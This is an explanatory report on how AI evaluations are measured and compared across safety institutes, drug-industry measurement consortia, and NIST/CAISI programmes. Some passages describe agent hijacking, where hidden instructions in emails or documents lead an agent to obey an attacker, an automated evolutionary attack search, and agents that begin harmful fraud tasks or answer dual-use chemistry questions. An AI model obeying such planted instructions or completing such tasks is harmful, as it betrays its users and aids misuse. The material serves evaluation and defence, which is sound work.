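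The British and American scores still disagreed. The institutes gave margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points without defining them, but these match the standard uncertainty expected from the 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set. Doubling them gives expanded uncertainties of 1.2 and 1.0, and an Eₙ between the two laboratories of −1.6 / √(1.2² + 1.0²), or −1.02, which is only just a failure. This understates the disagreement, because the margins seem to cover only the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which cannot explain a gap between laboratories that ask the same questions.

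The gap was much wider on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The British team got a score of 73.3, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the American team 82.7. By the same calculation, the Eₙ between the British and American results is −9.4. The teams had varied their prompts on purpose to see what would happen, so this gap doesn't mean that either team made a mistake. The Americans had the model reason before answering and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. In effect, the American team measured what the model could do with help, while the others measured how it responded to a plain request. An organiser who wanted to score these laboratories would first have to specify which of these was the measurand.

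### The same answers, different grades

The February 2025 exercise mainly compared graders. It covered two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages, including English and Telugu. The members translated or checked questions from three existing benchmarks, producing 6,000 new prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Singapore ran all the tests and had an AI model grade the answers. Members then reviewed the grades in the languages they knew. Only Australia and Japan repeated any of the tests on their own systems, in Mandarin and Japanese.

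*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that automated grades looked fairly similar across languages, but human reviewers found discrepancies in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. The reviewers also found that the criteria left room for interpretation, despite detailed guides. Most results came from a single run per language, and some languages had few reviewers.

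A separate part of the exercise, led by Britain, tested Mistral Large on cybersecurity. Britain ran 40 hacking tasks ten times each in English and Korean, and 13,000 French-designed prompts ten times each. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand and all used the same harness, Inspect, which avoided much of the reconciling of results afterwards. But a fault in a shared harness can affect every laboratory's results, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the result is right.

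In July 2025, the Network published results for AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the details in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Half of the exercise concerned fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent passed a task if it behaved safely, for example by refusing to obtain a fake passport. The larger of two agents passed 46 percent of tasks on average and the smaller 23 percent. These percentages are based on human annotators' grades. Two other AI models independently graded the same records.

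One AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The averages were about 23 and 28 percent, according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, *International joint testing exercise*. Because there were so few passes, graders who gave the same share of passes at random would have disagreed on nearly half the tasks. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, would therefore be roughly 0.4 to 0.5, far below the 0.80 that Caban proposed for deployment decisions.

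Human and AI graders sometimes disagreed about whether the task itself was harmful. For example, the AI graders classed a user's request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. They also disagreed about the agent's behaviour. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, humans failed it for the part it had done, while some AI graders passed it because it had not finished. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, though both were stricter in Mandarin. The human grades were not a firm reference value either, because annotators sometimes judged the same record differently and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess.

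### How much one laboratory's results vary

The other half of the July exercise covered cybersecurity and gave more evidence about repeatability. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on two sets of hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each task. On the easier set, InterCode, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. Anyone who ran each task only once could easily get a different list of solved tasks on a second run. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

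Each institute also changed some settings while holding the rest constant. Metrologists call this a ruggedness test and use it to find out which conditions a protocol has to specify. Rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. Doubling the limit on how much text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. Temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, affected only one of the two models. (The affected model is Model E in Seah and colleagues' paper but Model F in the UK AISI summary.) The models also encountered faults in the test environment on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed.

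Because the institutes changed different settings, these variations cannot show how far laboratories differ when they try to do the same thing.

### Two laboratories build the same test

Singapore and South Korea came closer to answering that question. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports on 12 office tasks in which an agent could leak information without anyone attacking it. In one task, the agent has to send meeting notes to everyone who attended, leaving out a remark about suing the other company. Each country's institute designed six of the tasks, and both ran all 12 ten times with each of three agents. The institutes agreed on the scenarios and scoring criteria but built their test software separately.

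The strictest measure is the share of runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Agent and scenarios | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|
| A, Singapore's scenarios | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| B, Singapore's scenarios | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| C, Singapore's scenarios | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| A, Korea's scenarios | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B, Korea's scenarios | 36.4% | 31.7% |
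| C, Korea's scenarios | 19.2% | 18.3% |

The laboratories agree to within 5 points in five of the six rows and differ by 23 points in the other. If random variation between runs were the only uncertainty, the Eₙ for that row would be about 1.3, so the gap probably reflects a difference between the two set-ups.

Some of the agreement hides differences on individual tasks. In Korea's runs, agent C met every criterion in 80 percent of its attempts at one of the staff onboarding tasks, compared with at most 40 percent in Singapore's. Its results on other tasks offset this gap, so its totals in the two countries were similar. With only ten attempts at each task, chance could account for some of the difference.

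The laboratories also ranked the agents differently. On Korea's scenarios, Singapore found that agent B met the most correctness criteria, followed by C and then A, while Korea's order was A, B, C. This is partly because Singapore left out 17 runs that had reached its step limit, eight of them by agent C. None of Korea's runs reached its own limit, which was defined differently. If those 17 runs had counted as failing every criterion, agent C would have come last in both laboratories, but B would still have led in Singapore and A in Korea.

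The AI grader did much better than in 2025. Baek and colleagues had replaced general judgements with 5 to 15 factual questions per task, such as whether an email contained an API key. People checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the grader on 99.3 percent of the criteria in Singapore and 95.6 percent in Korea. Agreement on whole runs, which is closer to what the 2025 exercise measured, was 91.7 percent in Singapore. These figures do not correct for chance, and the agents met most criteria, so chance alone would produce a good deal of agreement. Both institutes also used the same AI model as grader and as simulated user, so comparing their scores could not reveal an error in that model.

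### The Network's guidance

In July 2026, the Network published its first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), for organisations that test other companies' models. It covers existing automated tests and leaves out agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Several of its recommendations address faults that the joint exercises exposed. The guide recommends that evaluators number each version of a test, check AI graders against people on a representative sample, and keep full logs along with the model version, the settings and the company hosting the model. Recording the host matters because hosts can serve the same model "with materially different capabilities".

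The guide also addresses the SQuAD2.0 problem. Laboratories that want to compare models should always score the answers in the same way, but they may prompt each model differently if the aim is to find out what it can do. In that case, they should develop their prompts on one part of the benchmark and report the score on another. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. This prevents evaluators from fitting their prompts to the questions used for the final score, but it also makes that score less precise. If only 50 of 200 questions are left for the final score, the sampling uncertainty in the earlier example rises from 3.2 points to 6.5.

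The guide tells evaluators to detect a badly hosted model by checking that early results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published results, and to investigate large discrepancies. This would catch many faults, but it is a risky substitute for a reference value, because evaluators who look for errors only when their scores differ from the developer's will tend to end up with similar scores. The guide does not say how far the results of two competent laboratories may differ.

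According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network will next work on further guidance, particularly on agents.

### What a proficiency test would need

None of these exercises was a proficiency test, and the Network did not present them as proficiency tests. No organiser assigned a value to the model before the laboratories measured it. The human grades of 2025 came closest to an assigned value, but they were used to judge AI graders, not laboratories. No exercise had a criterion for passing. The teams knew which models they were testing, and in the pilot they met every week and corrected their results together. In a proficiency test, Singapore's 89.9 percent would have been kept as submitted, and the investigation would have come afterwards.

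A real test could begin with a frozen open-weight model, for the same reasons that such a model suits a benchmark's reference model. The organiser would specify the software and numerical precision for running it and send out newly written tasks that no participant had seen. The organiser could be a metrology institute or another body that neither builds models nor sells evaluations.

Holding two rounds would help to locate faults. In one, every laboratory would grade the same recorded answers, whose correct grades a panel of experts had already agreed. In the other, each laboratory would run the model itself. In the 2024 pilot, grading recorded answers would have exposed the error in extracting answers, but only a live run would have exposed the limit on answer length. The organiser could obtain the assigned value for the live round by running the model many times with a documented harness,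 and check it against the results of several experienced laboratories. If the measurand were the best score a laboratory could obtain, a result above the assigned value might show skill, so the main concern would be laboratories that scored low.

The comparison can use a frozen open model, which stays the same throughout, because it tests the laboratories and not the model. Critics could object that the most important models are hosted by companies that can change them at any time, and a laboratory might run its own copy of an open model well but still mishandle a hosted one. The organiser could therefore add a round in which every laboratory tests the same hosted model in the same week. The organiser could also test that model before, during and after the round, as a pilot laboratory does with a travelling standard, and discard the round if its own score changed.

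Secrecy is a bigger problem for tests of dangerous knowledge, because neither governments nor companies want to circulate questions about weapons. But a proficiency test can use harmless tasks with the same format, tools and grading, much as auditors of radiotherapy clinics measure the dose in a detector instead of a patient. Laboratories can run an open model on their own computers, so the sealed tasks need not pass through a company that might train on them. The organiser could publish the tasks after the round, and could identify each laboratory by a code number so that only the laboratory knew its own score. Harmless tasks would not show whether a laboratory understood the dangerous subject.

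Computing costs would probably be modest for a test of this size. In the Singapore-Korea study, each institute made 360 runs, and no combination of agent and task averaged more than about 13 minutes, so an institute's runs would have taken less than 80 hours even one after another. A very large open model would need expensive hardware, but a smaller one would be enough to check basic competence. The greater expense is paying people to build the software, grade the sample answers and write new sealed tasks for every round, since participants will have seen the old ones.

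## How do competitors build shared measurement tools together?

A test that detects kidney damage from one company's drugs would also work for its rivals' drugs, so no company wants to pay for it alone. Suppose validating such a test costs $30 million and the test would save each of 16 companies $5 million. Together they would save $80 million, but a company that paid the whole bill would lose $25 million. If all 16 share the cost, each pays about $1.9 million and ends up $3.1 million better off. A company that lets the other 15 pay keeps the full $5 million in savings if it can use the finished test. Economists call this free riding, and the FDA's rules allow it because any company can use a tool the agency has qualified.

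Money is only part of the problem. *The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium*, a 2007 overview, points out that qualifying a safety biomarker takes data on many compounds and that many companies hold the patents on such markers. A single patent owner could therefore hold up a panel that all the others wanted.

Drug companies have dealt with this by forming precompetitive consortia, in which competitors jointly develop tools or data that they all need but don't sell. A neutral organiser handles the data, since no company wants to show a rival its failures. A contract settles who may use the data and the patents, and regulators explain early what evidence would persuade them. Companies can still free ride, but only members get certain benefits, including a say in which tests the group develops and for what use. Public money often covers part of the cost.

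### The Critical Path Institute

The best-known organiser is the Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit in Tucson, Arizona. Raymond Woosley founded it in 2005 with help from the University of Arizona, the FDA and other supporters, according to *Critical Path Institute* (2025) by the Flinn Foundation, which was one of those supporters. C-Path took its name and purpose from the FDA's 2004 Critical Path report.

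C-Path received $20.7 million (43 percent) from the FDA and its parent department and $27.3 million from non-government sources in its 2025 financial year, according to its *FDA Acknowledgement* (2025). The federal share was about 55 percent in the early 2020s, according to acknowledgements in C-Path's publications, so the institute now depends more on other funders. The published totals do not separate drug companies from charities, so readers worried about industry influence cannot tell how much of the money came from industry.

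C-Path announced its Predictive Safety Testing Consortium in March 2006. Companies had developed newer safety tests. C-Path explains that their methods often differed, which left regulators unsure which to prefer, and that nobody had independently validated the tests. Pharmaceutical Executive reported that eight drug companies agreed to try out one another's laboratory methods for detecting kidney, muscle and liver damage. Each company would share the details of its methods, and others would check whether they could reproduce the results. C-Path would then compare the results and send a summary to the FDA, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

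This is an interlaboratory comparison with a different purpose from those in the previous section. The companies mainly wanted to find out whether the method was good, rather than how competent each laboratory was. Rivals are well suited to this job because, unlike the company that invented a marker, they have no reason to overlook its faults. They will also have to rely on the marker if regulators accept it.

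Pink Sheet's *Critical Path Consortium To Allow Patents But Preserve Access For Partners* (2006) reported that consortium members could patent methods they developed through the collaboration but had to give other members access. This let companies join without giving up their inventions, and it gave outsiders a reason to join because the rule guaranteed access only to members.

The consortium soon grew to 16 companies. Its first result was the kidney markers that American and European regulators accepted for rats in 2008. By 2015 it had 18 corporate members. They paid a fee and contributed research in kind, while the FDA provided a grant (Sauer, Walker and Porter, 2015). Regulators from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the consortium.

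Sauer and colleagues argue that regulators can work more closely with companies on a shared tool than on a drug. When an agency approves a drug, the company collects the revenue while the agency takes on a risk to public health, whereas companies, regulators and patients all stand to gain when it qualifies a tool. They add that the agencies still judge the evidence independently. All three worked for C-Path, and they do not address the possibility that a regulator who has helped to design a study may find it awkward to reject the result. But the history of the kidney panel suggests that working closely with the applicants did not make the FDA lenient, because its reviewers argued for a more cautious claim than the applicants had requested.

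The consortium's discussions with regulators also led to the "letter of support", which the FDA and the European Medicines Agency have been able to issue since 2014 for promising biomarkers that are not ready for qualification. In these letters, the agencies encourage companies to include the biomarker in their own studies and share the data. C-Path's consortium received the first letters and published summaries of the evidence behind them, which companies outside the group could use.

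Progress has been slow even with all this in place. The standard blood test for liver damage measures an enzyme called ALT, but doctors need better markers to tell liver injury from muscle injury. In 2015, the consortium hoped to qualify five liver markers, including glutamate dehydrogenase. About ten years later, in March 2025, C-Path announced that the consortium had advanced the glutamate dehydrogenase test.

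### Pooling patient records

Some of C-Path's other consortia collect records instead of running laboratory tests. In polycystic kidney disease, cysts enlarge the kidneys over decades, but kidney function may stay close to normal for much of that time, so a drug trial that enrolled patients at random might end before most of them got noticeably worse. Researchers suspected that total kidney volume, measured on a scan, would show which patients were about to decline, but no clinic had followed enough patients to prove it.

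C-Path's consortium for the disease converted the records of 2,355 patients from university registries and long-term studies to a common format and combined them. In 2016, the FDA qualified total kidney volume, used together with age and kidney function, for selecting trial patients who are likely to get worse quickly. The qualification did not allow a company to cite slower kidney growth as evidence that its drug works. The scans already existed, so nobody had to invent a marker or run a new trial. The obstacle was that different institutions held the scans.

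A data pool can also grow for years without producing a qualified tool. In type 1 diabetes, the blood level of a substance called C-peptide shows how much insulin a patient still makes. C-Path (2026) is expanding its C-peptide evidence to 74 trials, and the FDA is still evaluating the marker as a drug development tool.

### Europe's larger programme

The European Union and the European drug industry's trade association set up the Innovative Medicines Initiative in 2008. Its budget was about €2 billion in the first phase and about €3.3 billion in the second, and the EU provided roughly half. The EU's money went to universities and other public bodies, small companies and patient groups. Large drug companies received none of it and contributed mainly staff time, laboratory work and data. The Innovative Health Initiative replaced the programme in 2021 and also covers medical technology.

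Per year, this was several times C-Path's budget, but the money also paid for research on new medicines, so the two budgets cannot be used to compare spending on measurement. Several of the European projects built measurement tools. SAFE-T worked with C-Path's consortium on markers of kidney, liver and blood vessel injury. PROactive developed a measure of physical activity for people with chronic lung disease that combines a questionnaire with data from a movement sensor. The European Medicines Agency qualified this measure in 2018.

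In another project, eTOX, 13 companies pooled about 8,000 archived animal studies of nearly 2,000 compounds. The companies were reluctant to show one another the chemical structures of abandoned drugs, so they gave the sensitive data to Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit that acted as an "honest broker" and controlled who could see what. AI developers have a similar problem with transcripts of dangerous conversations and records of failed safeguards, and could adopt a similar solution.

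Critics of the European programme objected mainly to who set its priorities. In 2020, the campaign groups Global Health Advocates and Corporate Europe Observatory argued that companies had steered public money towards their own commercial interests. Their main example was a European Commission proposal for research to prepare vaccines before an epidemic, which the companies on the governing board had not taken up. The programme did fund substantial work on infectious disease, including Ebola and antibiotic resistance. But the episode shows that companies can influence a shared research programme by declining to contribute to projects they dislike.

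### The NIST consortium

NIST announced plans for an AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and work began early in 2024 with about 200 members. The members included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as universities, non-profits and local governments. Members sign a research agreement with NIST and contribute expertise, data, models or facilities.

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, broadened its mission to include promoting American AI, and invited new members to join the more than 280 it already had. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* said the consortium's activities had been unclear because NIST had not published records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

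NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes a December 2024 meeting at which members presented three pieces of work: a template for reporting how an organisation manages the risks of generative AI, ways to evaluate whether models could help people misuse chemistry and biology, and safeguards against deliberate misuse. But the notice mostly lists topics. It mentions members' "key takeaways" on biological evaluations without giving them, so outsiders could not use or criticise them.

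The reorganised consortium has six task groups, which NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describes:

| Task group | Intended work |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | "Zero drafts", early versions of standards to submit to private standards bodies |
| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Tools for NIST's programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | A ranked list of gaps and open questions in evaluation science |
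| Bias effects and limitations of generative AI | Work with a US intelligence research agency on misinformation, leaks, faulty reasoning and attacks |
| Documentation cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
| Chemical and biological security | Sharing of approaches to evaluation, restarted from the earlier consortium |

NIST expected the NIST AI Consortium to resume activity "in earnest" in August 2026. By 20 October, the consortium had kept its name, but a NIST notice described its purpose as building a measurement science for "super intelligence". According to the notice, only members will receive the complete list of activities, goals and outcomes, although NIST had earlier promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent".

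The zero drafts and the documentation templates come closest to what a medical consortium aims to produce. Several other groups plan to share approaches or identify gaps, which is reasonable for a young science but makes it hard to tell when they have succeeded. C-Path's consortium began with fewer than a dozen companies and a focus on specific organs, and 280 organisations with such varied interests are unlikely to agree as easily on what to build.

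### MLCommons and the Frontier Model Forum

MLCommons, a non-profit founded in 2020, has produced the clearest example of a shared AI test. The organization grew out of MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware, and its members include chip makers, AI developers and universities. Membership fees and sponsors pay for its work. Working groups of engineers and researchers write the tests, and a board drawn mainly from the members oversees them.

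In December 2024, MLCommons released AILuminate, which tests how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to requests in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Developers can practise on one set of 12,000 prompts, and MLCommons bases the official grade on a second, secret set of 12,000. A group of AI models evaluates the answers.

Most of the grades compare the chatbot with a reference built from small, openly available models. A chatbot is "good" if it gives between half and one and a half times as many unacceptable answers as the reference, and "very good" if it gives fewer than half as many. Suppose the reference gives 600 unacceptable answers out of 12,000. A chatbot with 900 would be at the upper limit of "good", and one with 290 would be "very good". The limit for "excellent" is fixed at fewer than 0.1 percent unacceptable answers, or fewer than 12 out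 of 12,000. None of the systems graded at the launch achieved it.

Much like the steel block in a hardness test, the reference makes grades comparable, but "good" means roughly as safe as other chatbots, which may not be safe enough for a particular use. AILuminate also began with single requests to a chatbot, so its grades provide little information about agents that use tools or about whether a model could help design a weapon.

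The Frontier Model Forum's membership is more like the drug safety consortium's. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The companies pay for it and control its board. They and several philanthropic donors also created a fund of more than $10 million for outside research on AI safety. Through 2025, the Forum's main publications were reports on good practice, including guidance on how to design safety evaluations and how to classify biological safety evaluations. In 2025 its members also agreed to share confidential information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

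AI companies could check each other's tests, as drug companies did with kidney markers. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step toward this in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. But each company used its own methods. To follow the drug companies' example, OpenAI would have had to run Anthropic's test on the same model as Anthropic, and a third party would have had to compare the scores.

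### What the AI groups lack

The medical consortia had data that members could not obtain alone, a specific tool to build, a regulator that could accept the tool and, eventually, published evidence. The AI groups have some of these features.

| Consortium | Shared data | Named tool as the goal | Regulator to accept it | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Path's safety consortium | Companies' results on one another's tests | Biomarkers for specific organs | FDA, European Medicines Agency | Regulators' reviews, papers and data summaries |
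| Innovative Medicines Initiative | In some projects, such as eTOX | In some projects | European Medicines Agency, for some tools | Varies by project |
| NIST consortium | A planned space for sharing | Draft standards and templates | None | Brief summaries |
| MLCommons (AILuminate) | Jointly written prompts | A graded safety benchmark | None | Grades, methods and sample prompts |
| Frontier Model Forum | Confidential reports between members | None through 2025 | None | Guidance on good practice |

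The missing regulator probably explains some of the other gaps. An accepted biomarker can change what drug companies are allowed to do in a trial, so they have a reason to agree on one marker and one use. An AI developer that helps refine a benchmark gets no such permission. It can use the score in its marketing, but it can also choose another benchmark on which its model looks better.

Competitors can build shared measurement tools without a regulator, as MLCommons did with AILuminate. Its members were already used to building benchmarks together, and buyers of computer hardware had made MLPerf worth the effort. Large customers could make AI safety tests similarly worthwhile by asking for them in contracts.

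### When members write their own test

An objection to all these groups is that companies will design tests their products pass. They can do this without falsifying anything, by leaving out the hazards they handle badly, setting a lenient threshold or insisting on years of further study.

Drug companies have some reason to want accurate safety markers, because a marker that misses kidney damage may lead a company to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug that later fails. But their interests differ from the public's. Sanofi, a long-standing member of C-Path's diabetes consortium, makes a diabetes drug and could gain if the FDA accepted C-peptide as a measure of treatment success. AI developers have less to gain from accuracy, because published benchmark scores serve as advertising and other people may suffer much of the harm if a test misses a danger.

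The most important safeguard in the medical cases is that the companies that build a tool do not decide whether it is good enough. FDA reviewers see the underlying data and publish their objections. C-Path also brings in universities and patient groups, and public grants reduce its dependence on any one company. MLCommons has academic members too, and its secret prompts make it harder for a developer to train a model to pass. But secrecy does not address how the hazards are chosen, and it prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the prompts.

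NIST has taken a different precaution. Under the consortium's agreement, it does not evaluate or endorse commercial products, so members have no ranking to manipulate. The agreement also limits members to a fixed statement about the consortium and requires them to clear any article for outside publication with NIST. These rules stop a company from presenting its membership as a seal of approval, but they would also make it hard for a university to tell the public that it thought a test was too lenient.

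## What are NIST and other public institutes building for AI?

Two groups do most of NIST's work on measuring AI. CAISI tests the most advanced models and writes guides to testing. The older Information Technology Laboratory runs evaluation programmes and drafts standards. Space.com reports in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* that, since an order of 29 September 2026, federal texts have used "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", although the legal definition is unchanged.

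The main American programmes produce quite different things:

| Programme | What it produces | Part of regulatory science |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800 guides | Advice on running, analysing and reporting tests | Method |
| Zero drafts | Early text for standards bodies | Standard |
| AI Technology Evaluation | Scores on data kept from developers | Test service |
| DualChem | 600 chemistry questions | Reference data |
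| ARIA | Tests with human users, and a toolkit | Method |
| CAISI's agreements with developers | Evaluations, often before release | Test service |

### Guides and draft standards

NIST AI 800-2 is the guide closest to everyday testing practice, and it covers benchmarks that software runs and grades automatically. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's readers as technical staff at companies that develop, use or independently test AI. The guide explains how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. According to Smith, it advises that such benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, checkable and stable over time, and less well when tasks are subjective or changing, or involve a person. Testing whether a model helps a beginner in a laboratory is therefore largely outside the guide's scope.

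NIST appears to have published only the initial draft of AI 800-2, dated 30 January 2026. The comment period closed on 31 March. Related documents cover statistical models (AI 800-3) and monitoring after release (AI 800-4). NIST added the draft on uplift studies in November.

These guides are more general than an FDA qualification, which names one tool and one use. An evaluator who follows AI 800-2 still has to judge whether a benchmark is good enough for the decision at hand. CAISI's work with the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the US government, is more specific. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that CAISI will help the agency choose benchmarks, interpret them, and test models in real federal workflows. The two also plan checklists for other agencies. A checklist for one kind of office work could come fairly close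 to a context of use, because the user, the task and the decision are known.

Private bodies write most American technical standards, so NIST pursues formal standards by writing a "zero draft," collecting public comments on it, and submitting it to one of those bodies. By a March briefing for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) had outlined two zero drafts, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models, but had not released the full text of either. The testing draft later went to a task group of the NIST consortium. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes the group's aim as helping people determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is sufficient for its intended uses, which is a matter of validation. A standards body could still rewrite or reject whatever NIST proposes.

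A separate programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, is mostly about compatibility and security. It supports open protocols for AI agents and research on how an agent should prove its identity, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*. Agents need such standards to work together, but a protocol for exchanging messages does not measure how well an agent performs.

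### Tests on sealed data

In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme, which tests models on data that their developers have not seen. MeriTalk reports that the first tests cover models that interpret images as well as text, on tasks from quantum science, genomics and public safety. A genomics laboratory, for example, can submit an original dataset with a task and learn how leading models perform on it. A developer can submit a model and learn how it compares with others across the whole collection of datasets.

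Because NIST supplies the data, metrics and scoring, the programme should avoid discrepancies like the three different scores one model received on GSM8K. However, as with any shared harness, a fault in NIST's software could affect every score, and a second laboratory could not find the fault by repeating the test unless NIST shared the sealed data.

Keeping the data sealed is harder when the model stays on the developer's servers, because the questions have to be sent there. CAISI began working on this problem in March with OpenMined, a non-profit. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes their aim as evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential.

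CAISI also helps outside organisations write tests. In October, its partnership with Scale AI, a company that produces data and evaluations for AI developers, released its first benchmark, DualChem. The benchmark contains 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models, which typically answered about half of the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67 percent correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

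Scale's research lead told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much uplift a beginner gets from a model. The reported figures instead measure how often a model is right and how often it answers. As with the virology test, researchers would need to run a trial with beginners before treating a DualChem score as a measure of uplift. The finding about refusals needs no such trial, because it describes how the models responded to the questions.

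### Tests with real users

NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) in May 2024 to study what happens when people use AI applications. Evaluators test an application with prepared prompts, with people who try to make it misbehave, and with people who use it normally. In one pilot scenario, the application had to give informed answers about television series without revealing the plot. This was a harmless stand-in for an application that has to protect confidential information.

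Stand-in information lets NIST test for leaks without handling real secrets. Only testing can show whether an application that withholds details of a season finale will also withhold a customer's medical records, just as only testing can show whether a virology score predicts laboratory work. Still, ARIA helps fill the gap in real-world testing that Weidinger and colleagues found.

NIST says ARIA is meant to give organisations the resources to evaluate their own systems and decide whether the effects of using them are good or bad. A consortium task group is to help build a toolkit for this. The toolkit may be more useful than any score from the pilot, because an application's effects depend so much on who uses it.

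### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and shifted its focus towards national security and American competitiveness.

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what the model can do. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other parts of government can take part through a task force called TRAINS,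 whose members include the energy and defence departments and the National Security Agency. These specialists may know things about weapons that a benchmark company does not.

NIST told its advisory committee that CAISI's agreements with partners also waive the usual terms of service so that CAISI staff can attack a model. CAISI shares its results confidentially to help improve safeguards and test methods. It also has agreements with evaluators such as METR, RAND and SecureBio that give it access to private benchmarks.

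Some of this work has produced methods others can use, including a test for "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent will read and obey them. CAISI built an imitation of Google's office software, had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files, and tested whether agents working in it would follow hidden instructions. It described the first experiments in January 2025 and released improved code for running such tests.

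CAISI then automated the search for attacks. A fixed list of attacks tends to make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. CAISI's system uses an evolutionary search, which varies an attack, keeps the versions that work best and varies them again. It measures how much of this effort a model withstands. The result depends on the search as well as on the model, and a better search might break the same model sooner. The result is therefore better used to compare models than to guarantee that any one of them is safe.

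NIST reported that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones in tests with this system. CAISI's stated aims include supporting the adoption of American AI abroad, so it has an interest in that result. The result may well be correct, and others can check part of the method using the released code, but the comparison would be more convincing if a laboratory in a third country repeated it.

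### Directors, money and publication

CAISI's position within the government has been unstable in 2026. In April, the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May, the Commerce Department, NIST's parent department, took down the part of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments.

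Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since been acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the assessments had stopped. On 12 October, Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA, which carried the story. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

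The arrangement that followed seems looser. On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cited two anonymous former officials, who said the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Cairncross, one of the two supervisors named in October, then lost his post, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported later that month. Kirsten Davies, the defence department's chief information officer, is to succeed him.

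Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Neither group can yet point to a finding that changed. The effect of halting publication is more definite, because outsiders cannot examine an unpublished assessment or try to reproduce it, whereas they could read the FDA reviewers' objections to the kidney panel.

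CAISI can apparently still publish methods, but not the results of applying them to a particular company's model. The Associated Press wrote that the centre had stopped publishing its research, but DualChem had come out in October and the draft on uplift studies followed on 24 November.

The centre's budget is small for such a wide remit. The Associated Press puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years, and says the British institute gets almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. A bill in the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise the American figure to $20 million and write the centre's duties into law. A more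 ambitious draft would authorise $100 million.

### Britain's two institutes

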